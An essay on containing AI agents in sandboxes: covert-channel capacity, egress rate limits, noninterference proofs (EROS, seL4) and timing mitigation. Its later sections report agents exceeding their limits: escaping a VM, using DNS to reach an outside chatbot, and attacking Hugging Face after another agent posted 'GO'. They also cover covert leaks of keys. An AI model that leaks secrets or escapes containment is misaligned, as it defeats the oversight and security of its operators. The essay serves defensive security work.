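| 1 megabyte | 2.5 years | 93 days | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabyte | 2,500 years | 250 years | 2.5 years |

The guide makes the same point with two examples. In the first, a system holds up to 10,000 classified satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. An image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so an attacker can get at most 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which the guide treats as a negligible threat. In the second, a system produces 64-bit keys that stay valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, which is five million times lower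 than the acceptable rate in the first example.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity can be misleading about short messages because it is a long-run average. They describe a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes one tick, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero as the message grows. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, but it can still deliver four bits in 15 ticks.

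A channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. If sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, a 256-bit key would never get through, but a four-digit PIN needs only 14 bits, or 16,383 ticks, which takes about 16 seconds at a thousand ticks per second. A channel that delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The designer decides how many bits may leak, within what time and with what accuracy. Accuracy matters because a partial leak can be enough. An attacker who learns 200 bits of a 256-bit key can feasibly find the remaining 56 by brute force. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* later similarly distinguished systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes from systems that fail only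 if information escapes fast enough for long enough.

Copying a source repository out of an agent sandbox takes a sustained leak, but a brief one is enough for a password. A customer who sets a rate limit to protect the repository may therefore have no protection for the password.

Rates also add up across channels. The Orange Book sets its thresholds for each channel separately, but the 1993 guide recommends considering the total when assessing the threat to a particular system. If a customer runs 100 sandboxes and limits each to 1 bit per second, together they can send 100 bits per second, which the Orange Book calls high.

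Millen listed reasons to doubt that attackers would bother with covert channels. The hostile program has to find the data, encode it and send it slowly while a second program receives it, all without raising an alarm. But the security specialist Bob Morris said at a workshop that at least one malicious party had tried it.

### Slowing the channel or adding noise

A channel's capacity per unit of time is the information that gets through in each use, divided by the average time each use takes. Moskowitz and Kang point out that a designer can therefore reduce capacity by slowing each use or adding noise. Either change can also slow down legitimate programs.

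In one example, every user with access to more sensitive data has to approve a database update, and the person requesting it learns only whether it went through. A hostile program that holds secrets can send one bit at a time by approving or refusing, and random refusals by other users add noise. If there are 13 other users and everyone refuses 10% of updates at random, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. However, even once the hostile program is gone, an ordinary update still needs almost five attempts on average.

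Some kinds of noise slow a system much less. The 1993 guide describes "fuzzy time", which randomly distorts the clock that programs can read, and reports that it slowed one system by only 5–6%. This works when the sender and receiver share the distorted clock. An outsider who watches a sandbox's requests arrive over the internet has their own clock, so the customer has to control when the requests leave.

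### The pump

Kang and Moskowitz's pump carries messages from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one. Data is supposed to flow only in that direction, but the sender needs an acknowledgement that each message arrived. A hostile program on the more sensitive side can therefore send information out by varying how quickly it acknowledges messages. The pump is designed to limit this covert timing channel by adding random delays, while hardly slowing honest users.

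The pump is a trusted device between the two systems. It stores each incoming message in a buffer, waits for a random time and then acknowledges the message itself. It delivers the message to the recipient separately. The average wait follows the recipient's recent speed, which the pump calculates as a moving average over the recipient's last *m* acknowledgements.

In normal use, the sender slows to about the speed at which the recipient accepts messages, as it would have to anyway, so the buffer rarely fills and performance hardly suffers. If a hostile recipient delays one acknowledgement to send a signal, the delay changes the average only slightly, and the random wait obscures the change. A longer delay would be easier to detect but would also slow the messages that follow.

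Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity with an ordinary protocol at 1/*O* bits per unit of time, where *O* is the minimum time an acknowledgement takes. For a pump whose buffer holds *n* messages, the bound is 1/(*nO*), provided the moving average covers at least *n* acknowledgements. If an acknowledgement takes at least 10 milliseconds, a pump with room for 100 messages would reduce the bound from 100 bits per second to 1.

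The argument for this bound is not a complete proof. Kang and Moskowitz examined three ways a hostile recipient might use the pump. For the third, in which the recipient signals through the moving average, they judged that the bound still held but said a full analysis would be complicated. They also left simulations for later work. In their 1994 paper they add that the pump makes it hard to send even a very small message quickly, which also helps with the short-message problem.

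A pump would suit a sandbox that only receives data. In the three-stage bug fix, for example, the fetch stage could pass the issue and packages to the repair stage through a pump, and only acknowledgements would come back. A pump would not help with the agent's own requests, because they carry information out of the sandbox in their content as well as their timing.

### Sending outputs on a schedule

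*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that holds back each of a program's outputs and releases it at a time set by the mitigator. It can be used without knowing how the program works, which is useful when an agent has just written it. The paper shows that this kind of mitigator can keep the information in the timing below any chosen limit, though it slows the output.

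One version doubles the interval between outputs whenever the program falls behind. Suppose the mitigator plans to release one output every second. As long as the program has an output ready each time, the timing follows the schedule and reveals nothing. If nothing is ready at the planned time, the mitigator changes the interval to two seconds, then to four after the next miss. The only thing an observer can learn from the timing is when the misses happened.

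Because the interval keeps doubling, there can be at most log₂(*T* + 1) misses in *T* seconds. Each miss has at most *T* possible times, so the timing can carry no more than about (log₂ *T*)² bits, which is about 270 bits in a day and 620 in a year. A steady channel of 1 bit per second could carry 86,400 bits in a day and more than 31 million in a year. The 270-bit figure overstates the limit because later misses have fewer possible times, but a short password needs far fewer bits than that.

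After ten misses, this simple mitigator would release only one output every 17 minutes. A coding agent tends to send a burst of requests, run tests for several minutes and then send another burst, so it would often miss planned times. The customer could instead have the proxy send meaningless requests whenever the agent has nothing to send, much as Lampson suggested generating spurious disk activity. If nobody outside can distinguish these from real requests, the timing carries no information. However, the customer pays for the extra traffic, and real requests still have to wait for their scheduled times.

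A mitigator at the network boundary also doesn't control timing that an outsider can observe elsewhere, such as through a processor cache that two sandboxes share. Cock, Ge and colleagues studied a cache channel on seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system kernel, and a channel in the response times of encryption software. They wrote that timing channels were still beyond formal analysis, so they measured them, collecting 2,000 hours of observations. One countermeasure they tested was releasing a server's responses at predetermined times.

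### Measuring the unexplained part of web traffic

The *n* log₂(*k*) bound is easy to apply when the customer has listed every permitted request. Ordinary web traffic has no such list, and counting all its bytes greatly overstates how much it could leak. Borders and Prakash, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008), found that half an hour on a social network produced more than 1.3 megabytes of requests. That is enough space for about 195,000 credit card numbers, but most of the bytes were repeated or predictable.

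Their method predicts each request from information already outside the computer, such as earlier requests, the server's replies and the rules of the protocol. It counts only the changes needed to turn the predicted request into the real one. For example, the browser's name and version count in full the first time they are sent, and not again unless they change.

If the user follows one of *n* links on a page, the method counts log₂(*n*) bits, however long the web address is. The calculation is the same for a request with *n* permitted forms. A checkbox counts as at most one bit, and text the user types into an empty form field counts in full. The method also counts bits for loading a page's images in an unexpected order or leaving some out. It doesn't need to recognise sensitive data, so encrypting the data before sending it doesn't reduce the count.

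Borders and Prakash tested the method on six half-hour browsing sessions:

| Session | Bytes in requests | Unexplained bytes | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web mail | 619,661 | 37,218 | 6.0% |
| Sports news | 1,187,579 | 49,785 | 4.2% |
| News | 502,208 | 16,582 | 3.3% |
| Shopping | 913,226 | 26,390 | 2.9% |
| Social network | 1,404,251 | 15,453 | 1.1% |
| Blog | 108,565 | 351 | 0.3% |

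The blog had the best result because none of its links depended on JavaScript. On the other sites, JavaScript and advertisements generated addresses that the method couldn't find among the page's links, so it counted them in full. These errors make the estimate too high, which is safer for an upper limit than making it too low. The 2008 version did not measure timing, so the figures limit only the information contained in the requests themselves.

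*Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) is the full version of the work. Borders's patent application from the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, reports that the algorithms discounted 98.5% of the bytes in real browsing traffic.

For a coding agent, the method would work best on activities such as reading documentation, where the agent mostly follows links. Borders and Prakash acknowledge that it would not work well for email, because most of the information is in text the sender writes freely. Prompts, commits and comments have the same problem. A similar method could discount the earlier conversation that a prompt often repeats, but it would have to count a source file in full the first time the agent sent it to the model.

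The method also requires decrypted traffic, because the proxy has to read the requests and replies to make its predictions. But it lets the customer set a much lower alarm threshold. To permit the social-network session, a limit on raw bytes would have to exceed 1.4 megabytes per half hour, while a limit on unexplained bytes could be about 16 kilobytes.

### Limits on total uploads

A customer can also limit how fast data can leave, whatever it contains. The time needed to copy an asset is its size divided by the permitted rate. The limit protects a large asset if this time is longer than the defender needs to notice and stop the transfer.

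Anthropic limits the rate of outgoing traffic to protect model weights, the very large set of numbers that a model learns in training. *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the computing environments that hold the weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the transfer. Because the weights are so large, sending them at a restricted rate takes longer, which allows more time to detect the theft. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before detection, even after compromising much of the company's systems.

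At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to send, a ten-megabyte project archive would take ten seconds, and a 256-bit (32-byte) key would take about 32 microseconds. Reducing the limit to 1 kilobyte per second would increase the time to about 32 years for the file and almost three hours for the archive, but the key would still take only about 0.03 seconds. A thief might also settle for a compressed or partial copy of a large file, so the defender has to base the calculation on the smallest version worth stealing.

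Legitimate traffic determines how low the limit can go. An environment that stores model weights may have little reason to send out large amounts of data, but a coding agent sends source code to a model and pushes commits as part of its normal work. A limit that permits a day of that work may also permit a copy of a small repository. Anthropic found that it had to understand how data was leaving its internal systems to introduce the controls, and that this also helped it detect and respond to incidents. A customer would have to understand how data leaves its sandboxes before choosing a limit.

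Better measurement still can't rule out the leak of a key. In Borders and Prakash's test, the blog session had the fewest unexplained bytes, but its 351 bytes in half an hour were enough to carry ten 256-bit keys. To rule out the leak of one such key, the customer would have to keep the total across all channels well below 256 bits for as long as the key is valid, and few coding tasks could continue under that limit.

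Keeping the key outside the sandbox avoids this calculation. If the sandbox does need a credential, a short lifetime can help, as in the guide's example of keys that last eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a 256-bit token takes 43 minutes to leak, so a token that expires after 15 minutes would be useless by the time it had fully leaked. Expiry does not help with other short secrets, such as the name of a company that the customer plans to buy. The name may stay sensitive for months, and an outsider who already has a list of 1,000 candidates needs only ten bits to identify it.

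## What a proof of isolation would have to establish

A rate limit bounds how much a sandbox can leak, but it doesn't prevent leaks entirely. A customer who wants proof that nothing leaks needs a proof of noninterference.

### Noninterference in words and symbols

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea of noninterference for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with an outsider if nothing the group does can change anything the outsider later sees. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, noninterference became a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

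In symbols, let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users, in the order the computer receives them. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the secret group's commands, and let view(*w*) be everything the outsider sees when the computer carries out *w*. Noninterference requires

view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*)) for every sequence *w*.

Suppose a secret user creates three files, and the outsider can only ask how many files exist. The outsider sees 3 but would have seen 0 without the secret user's commands, so the equation fails even though the outsider can't read any of the files. One counterexample like this is enough to disprove noninterference, but testing can't prove it because there are always more command sequences to try.

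In an agent sandbox, the secret is usually a file rather than a series of commands, so it is easier to compare two runs. Both runs have the same task, the same public material and the same actions by the outsider. They differ only in the secret, which is *s* in one run and *s*′ in the other. Isolation then requires

view(*s*) = view(*s*′) for every pair of secrets.

If the system is randomized, as language models usually are, the two views need only have the same probability distribution. The outsider then learns nothing about the secret, however long they watch. This guarantee is stronger than zero capacity, because a zero-capacity channel can still leak a short secret.

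### Two runs that differ in one file

Suppose an agent tests a project and backs it up to Depot. A file in the project names a company the customer plans to buy, which is Alder in one run and Birchwood in the other. The proxy allows only the customer's own Depot account, and all traffic is encrypted.

| Visible on the network | Run with "Alder" | Run with "Birchwood" |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts, in order | Package mirror, then Depot | Package mirror, then Depot |
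| Number of requests | 12 | 12 |
| Size of the backup | 48,210 bytes | 48,214 bytes |
| Time of the backup | 61 seconds after the start | 61 seconds after the start |

The backups differ by four bytes because one name is four letters longer. Anyone who can see the size and has a list of likely companies can rule out names of the wrong length. Padding every backup to the same size would fix this, but even without hostile instructions, the runs would still differ and break the equation if the agent looked up the company's website or took longer over one of the tests.

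A proof also has to specify which observers count as outsiders, because the result depends on what they can see. Another Depot tenant normally can't see the size of the customer's backup, but someone monitoring the network can, and Depot can read the backup itself.

A trusted program outside the sandbox could encrypt the backup with the customer's key, pad it to a fixed size and send it at a fixed time. As long as the encryption is sound, this would hide the company's name even from Depot. The same method does not work for prompts to a hosted model, because the model has to read them.

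### Five premises about the whole system

The agent's requests go from the sandbox to the proxy, which forwards some of them to the service. Other tenants see whatever the service shows them. Their view is independent of the secret if the forwarded requests are the same whatever the secret is, or if the service hides any differences. Coding agents nearly always depend on the service to hide the differences, because their requests are about private code.

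A proof for the whole system would draw on five premises:

| Premise | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every path out of the sandbox goes through the proxy | A proof for one small kernel, excluding timing, and tests of commercial sandboxes | A proof for the systems that most agents run on |
| The proxy fixes the host, account and operation | Tests of individual proxies | A proof that the proxy's code enforces its rules |
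| The service keeps its tenants apart | The provider's promise | Evidence that a customer can check |
| The form and timing of requests don't depend on secrets | Proven limits on timing when a mitigator schedules the outputs | A coding agent that works this way |
| Shared hardware leaks nothing | Measurements, and proofs about simplified models | A proof for a real processor |

If no request depended on a secret in any way, the customer could keep the secret without the account check or the separation of tenants, but would still need the proxy to cover every path and the hardware not to leak.

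*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu et al., 2026) uses "complete mediation" to mean that a trusted component checks every request. The paper examines eleven real attacks on AI agents. All of them involved an insecure flow of information, and three involved a failure of complete mediation. In one of the eleven, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown hosts, but ran one network diagnostic command without asking. That command's DNS lookup could carry API keys to an attacker's server.

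A virtual machine does not guarantee mediation either. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly defeated VM containment. The firm concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many exploitable parts, such as a virtual display, to hold a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

The evidence for the proxy's rules also comes from tests. Zhao's proxy refused ten attacks written to test it, and Ghosh's tests found six faults in an egress proxy. Many deployments don't yet have rules this specific. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an agent with limits on which endpoint it could call but not on whose reservation it could act on. It recommends tying each action to the identity behind it, the operation, the resource and the conditions that apply.

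Customers have little more than the provider's assurance that tenants are kept separate. Depot would have to hide more than file contents, because one tenant's activity could also affect whether another finds a file name already taken, how quickly the service replies, or whether a shared cache already holds an item. Google's documentation says that its service perimeters don't fully control metadata such as bucket names.

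### What the EROS and seL4 proofs cover

In 2000, Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof about confinement in EROS, a research operating system. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* describes EROS as a pure capability system, meaning a program can reach an object only through a capability, an unforgeable permission that the kernel enforces. Shapiro and Weber modelled a broad class of such systems and proved that if a program passes a few checks on its capabilities before it starts, it can't overtly send anything out except through channels the customer has authorised. The proof covers the model rather than the kernel's code, and it leaves out covert channels.

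A sandbox with a connection to Depot would fail those checks, because the program would start with a capability that leads outside the sandbox. The customer could authorise the connection, but the proof would then not limit what the program sends through it.

An API key is harder to confine than an EROS capability. A program that can read the key can leak it through a covert channel one bit at a time, and whoever collects the bits has the key. Nobody can rebuild an EROS capability from bits, so a program can't leak it this way. A customer gets much the same protection by keeping the key in the proxy.

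In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel, which divides a computer into partitions, enforce a policy on which partitions may send information to which others. The proof assumes that all the code in the partitions is hostile, works together and knows how the whole system is set up. A partition can run a complete copy of Linux, so it could hold a coding agent's usual tools.

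The property they proved, called nonleakage, also compares two runs. Let *a* and *b* be two possible states of the computer, and let *p* be one partition. Let *D* be the set of partitions that the policy allows to influence *p*, directly or through others, over the next *n* steps. Nonleakage requires that

if *a* and *b* match on *D* and on the scheduler, then *p* is the same in both after *n* steps.

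The two states may differ in anything outside *D*, including other partitions' secrets. Since *p* ends up the same either way, no information about those secrets can have reached it.

seL4's partitions take turns on a fixed timetable, so each can work out how many steps the others have taken. Murray and colleagues did not use the purge equation because it would forbid even this. Nonleakage allows a partition to know that those steps took place, but hides what happened in them.

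The policy can also require information to pass through an intermediary. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the proof, show internet traffic passing through a malware filter. For an agent, the policy could let the sandbox send to the proxy and the proxy send to the network, with no direct route between the sandbox and the network. The theorem would establish that, apart from timing, everything leaving the sandbox goes through the proxy, but it would not limit what the proxy forwards.

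An earlier proof that the C code matches a more abstract specification took about 25 person-years. Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage for the specification, then used the earlier proof to show that it also holds for the code. They estimate that this saved about nine-tenths of the effort.

This step needs care because a program can match its specification and still leak. If a specification allows a program to output any number, a program that always outputs a secret number satisfies it. Murray and colleagues chose a form of the property that excludes such cases. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof linking the C code to the binary that the computer runs. Murray and Sewell point out that system builders then don't have to trust the compiler either.

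The 2013 theorem applies only to a computer with one processor whose hardware and start-up code work correctly. It also requires that devices not write directly to memory and that partitions check devices for new data instead of receiving interrupts. No partition may destroy a channel to another, because the channel's disappearance would itself be a signal. An ordinary cloud server would not qualify, because it has many processors and its network cards write directly to memory.

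### Timing and shared processors

A proof can be correct and still miss a channel that its model leaves out. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, divides the work into identifying security needs, stating them formally, modelling the system and verifying the result, and only the last step is a matter of proof. The seL4 model counts timer ticks but doesn't represent how long each instruction takes, so the theorem doesn't cover leaks through caches.

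Murray and colleagues also describe a timing channel in the kernel's scheduling. If a partition makes a system call just before its turn ends, the kernel may finish the call before switching to the next partition, which cuts into that partition's time. The kernel could refuse calls near the end of a turn, but that would reduce performance, and they leave the choice to whoever deploys the system. They argue that ordinary modern hardware can't fully exclude timing channels, and that the realistic aim is to reduce them according to the risk.

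Later work on seL4 was more ambitious. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) presents "time protection" as a systematic way to prevent timing channels. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the larger caches, clears the processor's short-term state between turns, and makes every switch take the same time. In 2023, Robert Sison and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that this approach works in a general model of an operating system. The result applies to a particular processor only if the model includes everything in the processor that affects timing.

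Customers can avoid part of this problem by renting a whole machine, so that no other tenant shares its processor, but the machine may still share a network and storage with other tenants.

### Designs that would meet the definition

The simplest way to achieve noninterference is to give the sandbox no path out. The customer then runs the model on its own hardware and supplies all packages in advance. Outsiders see nothing, as long as there is no hidden path.

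Another option is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. Two runs that differ only in the secret are then identical inside the sandbox, so even unrestricted internet access can't leak it. SplitBench, the grading framework by Houlamy and colleagues, does this with the answers to coding tests. A trusted program keeps the answers, sends test inputs to the environment where the agent's code runs, and checks the outputs. Hostile code can take over that environment without finding the answers. Everything in SplitBench except the answers and a random seed can be public. But this approach doesn't help an agent that has to edit private code.

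The customer can also finalize every request before the sandbox receives any secrets. A prefetched package snapshot works this way, because the downloads finish before the agent sees the private code. A package list taken from a private project reveals which packages the project uses, so the customer can either treat that list as public or download the same standard set for every project.

While the agent works, the proxy could send one encrypted message of constant size to the customer's own server every minute, whether or not the agent had anything to report. Someone watching the network would see the same traffic in every run.

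| Design | What the proof still has to assume | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
| No path out | No hidden path, including through hardware | Use a hosted model or any other outside service |
| No secrets inside | No secret gets in by mistake | Work on private code |
| Requests fixed in advance | The proxy keeps to the schedule, and there is no hidden path | Choose new requests after reading private code |

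The three-stage bug fix only partly satisfies noninterference. The fetch stage satisfies it because it finishes before anything reads the private code. The later stages don't if the model provider and the people who receive the patch count as outsiders, because the prompts and the patch depend on that code.

### Allowing a limited release

Useful programs often have to reveal something about private data. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give the example of a login page, which has to reveal whether the password was correct. Even a perfect login page therefore violates noninterference.

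Researchers deal with this by specifying what the program may release. If *f*(*s*) is the permitted information about the secret *s*, the requirement becomes

view(*s*) = view(*s*′) whenever *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′).

For the login page, *f* is whether the password matches. The outsider may learn that but nothing else about the password.

An agent makes a release of this kind when it may answer a stranger's bug report only with one of three set replies. Even if the number and timing of the replies are fixed, a hundred of them could carry about 158 bits, so the customer also needs a limit on the total.

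A bound like this is much less useful for a patch, because a size limit large enough for most patches is also large enough for a password. So the customer still has to restrict who receives the patch.

### When the customer can't inspect the provider's code

Even if a provider separates its tenants perfectly, customers usually can't examine the code that does it. Attestation partly solves this. The service's processor signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and the customer's proxy sends data only if someone trustworthy has examined that version. This establishes which code is running, but the code may still have faults, and the customer still has to trust the maker of the processor.

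Ryoan, a system that Tyler Hunt and colleagues presented in 2016, uses attestation to run untrusted code on a customer's secret data. The customer trusts neither the program nor the company that owns the machine. Ryoan runs in enclaves, areas of memory that the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Each enclave contains a sandbox that the customer can check by attestation, and the program runs inside that sandbox. The program's owner can keep the code secret because the customer never has to see it.

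The program receives a whole request before it starts work. The sandbox erases the program's memory before the next request, which meets Lampson's requirement that a confined program remember nothing between calls. The program can't open its own network connections. The sandbox encrypts the output and sets its size according to the size of the input, so the output's size reveals nothing about the data except the input's size.

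These protections slow the program down because the sandbox has to check the program's memory accesses, reset it between requests and pad its output. Hunt and colleagues made resetting faster by restoring the program from a clean snapshot instead of restarting it. They tested Ryoan on email filtering, health analysis, image processing and translation. The design does not deal with leaks through hardware such as caches.

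This approach would suit a hosted language model, which can take a prompt, return an answer and keep nothing, but not a code host, which exists to store data and show it to other people.

The customer can also use a service that has no other tenants, such as its own code host or an open-weight model on its own machines. Outsiders then have no account from which to collect data. But running a service in-house does not separate the sandboxes that use it, as OpenAI's internal package mirror showed, so sandboxes that must not share secrets need separate copies.

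### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

The incidents at OpenAI and other companies in 2026 led to a public argument about whether sandboxes can contain capable agents. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes two camps. Many security engineers think AI companies simply need better infrastructure. Many alignment researchers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent will escape any sandbox, and that useful agents need too much outside information to be sealed off. In their view, the only solution is to build agents that don't want to escape.

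Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, agrees with the engineers that AI companies have not implemented containment properly, so the failures so far don't show whether it can work. Failures were still happening when Green wrote the essay. In late September, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot.

But Green doubts that better sandboxes would be enough. A sandbox can force all traffic through a single point, but something still has to check that traffic. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so another model has to check it, and the company has to trust that model. Green cites analysts at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of the Hugging Face attack. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

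This is a good argument against relying on content inspection, but it does not apply to a sandbox that holds no secrets or sends requests on a fixed schedule. Those designs don't need anyone to judge what a message means, but they remove much of the access that, according to Green, makes agents useful.

Christodorescu and colleagues are more optimistic about containment. They argue that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforce security outside it. They attribute the agents' misuse of OpenAI's package mirror to a failure to apply known principles and don't see it as evidence that containment can't work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes a related case for predictable controls at several layers, from hardware to applications.

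Christodorescu and colleagues share Green's distrust of using one model to guard another, because nobody can specify exactly what the guard will permit. They also concede that enforcing a policy doesn't make it the right policy. Turning a user's request into precise rules is still an unsolved problem. Houlamy and colleagues note that Christodorescu and colleagues argue for a position and leave the design of such systems open.

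A new rule that only removes permitted actions keeps every forbidden action forbidden, but it can break noninterference. The claimed advantage of explicit rules, that a developer can tighten them safely, therefore holds only for actions. Suppose a sandbox sends the same status message every minute, and a new rule blocks the message whenever the agent has a secret file open. The rule permits less, but anyone who notices a missing message now learns that the agent is using the file.

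Keeping a proof valid would also be difficult in a research laboratory. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who says thousands of researchers constantly change the environments in which agents train. Any change can undermine the assumptions behind the security design. Similarly, the seL4 theorem stops applying if somebody adds a device that can write directly to memory. The customer would need to check the proof's conditions automatically whenever a sandbox starts, much as EROS checks a program's capabilities.

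Green is most worried about agents that follow instructions from the wrong people. In the OpenAI incident, one agent had judged attacking Hugging Face to be clearly unethical, but reversed that judgment when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green expects hostile instructions to spread in the same way between personal agents, through email and shared documents, without any agent leaving its sandbox. Meta's personal agent Muse denies the model access to credentials and leaves final decisions to a component that follows fixed rules, but Green still expects a worm to hit it eventually.

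Preventing secrets from leaving would not stop such a worm. Stopping it would require noninterference in the opposite direction, meaning that nothing an outsider writes could change what the agent does. An agent that reads its user's email and acts on it can't meet that condition.
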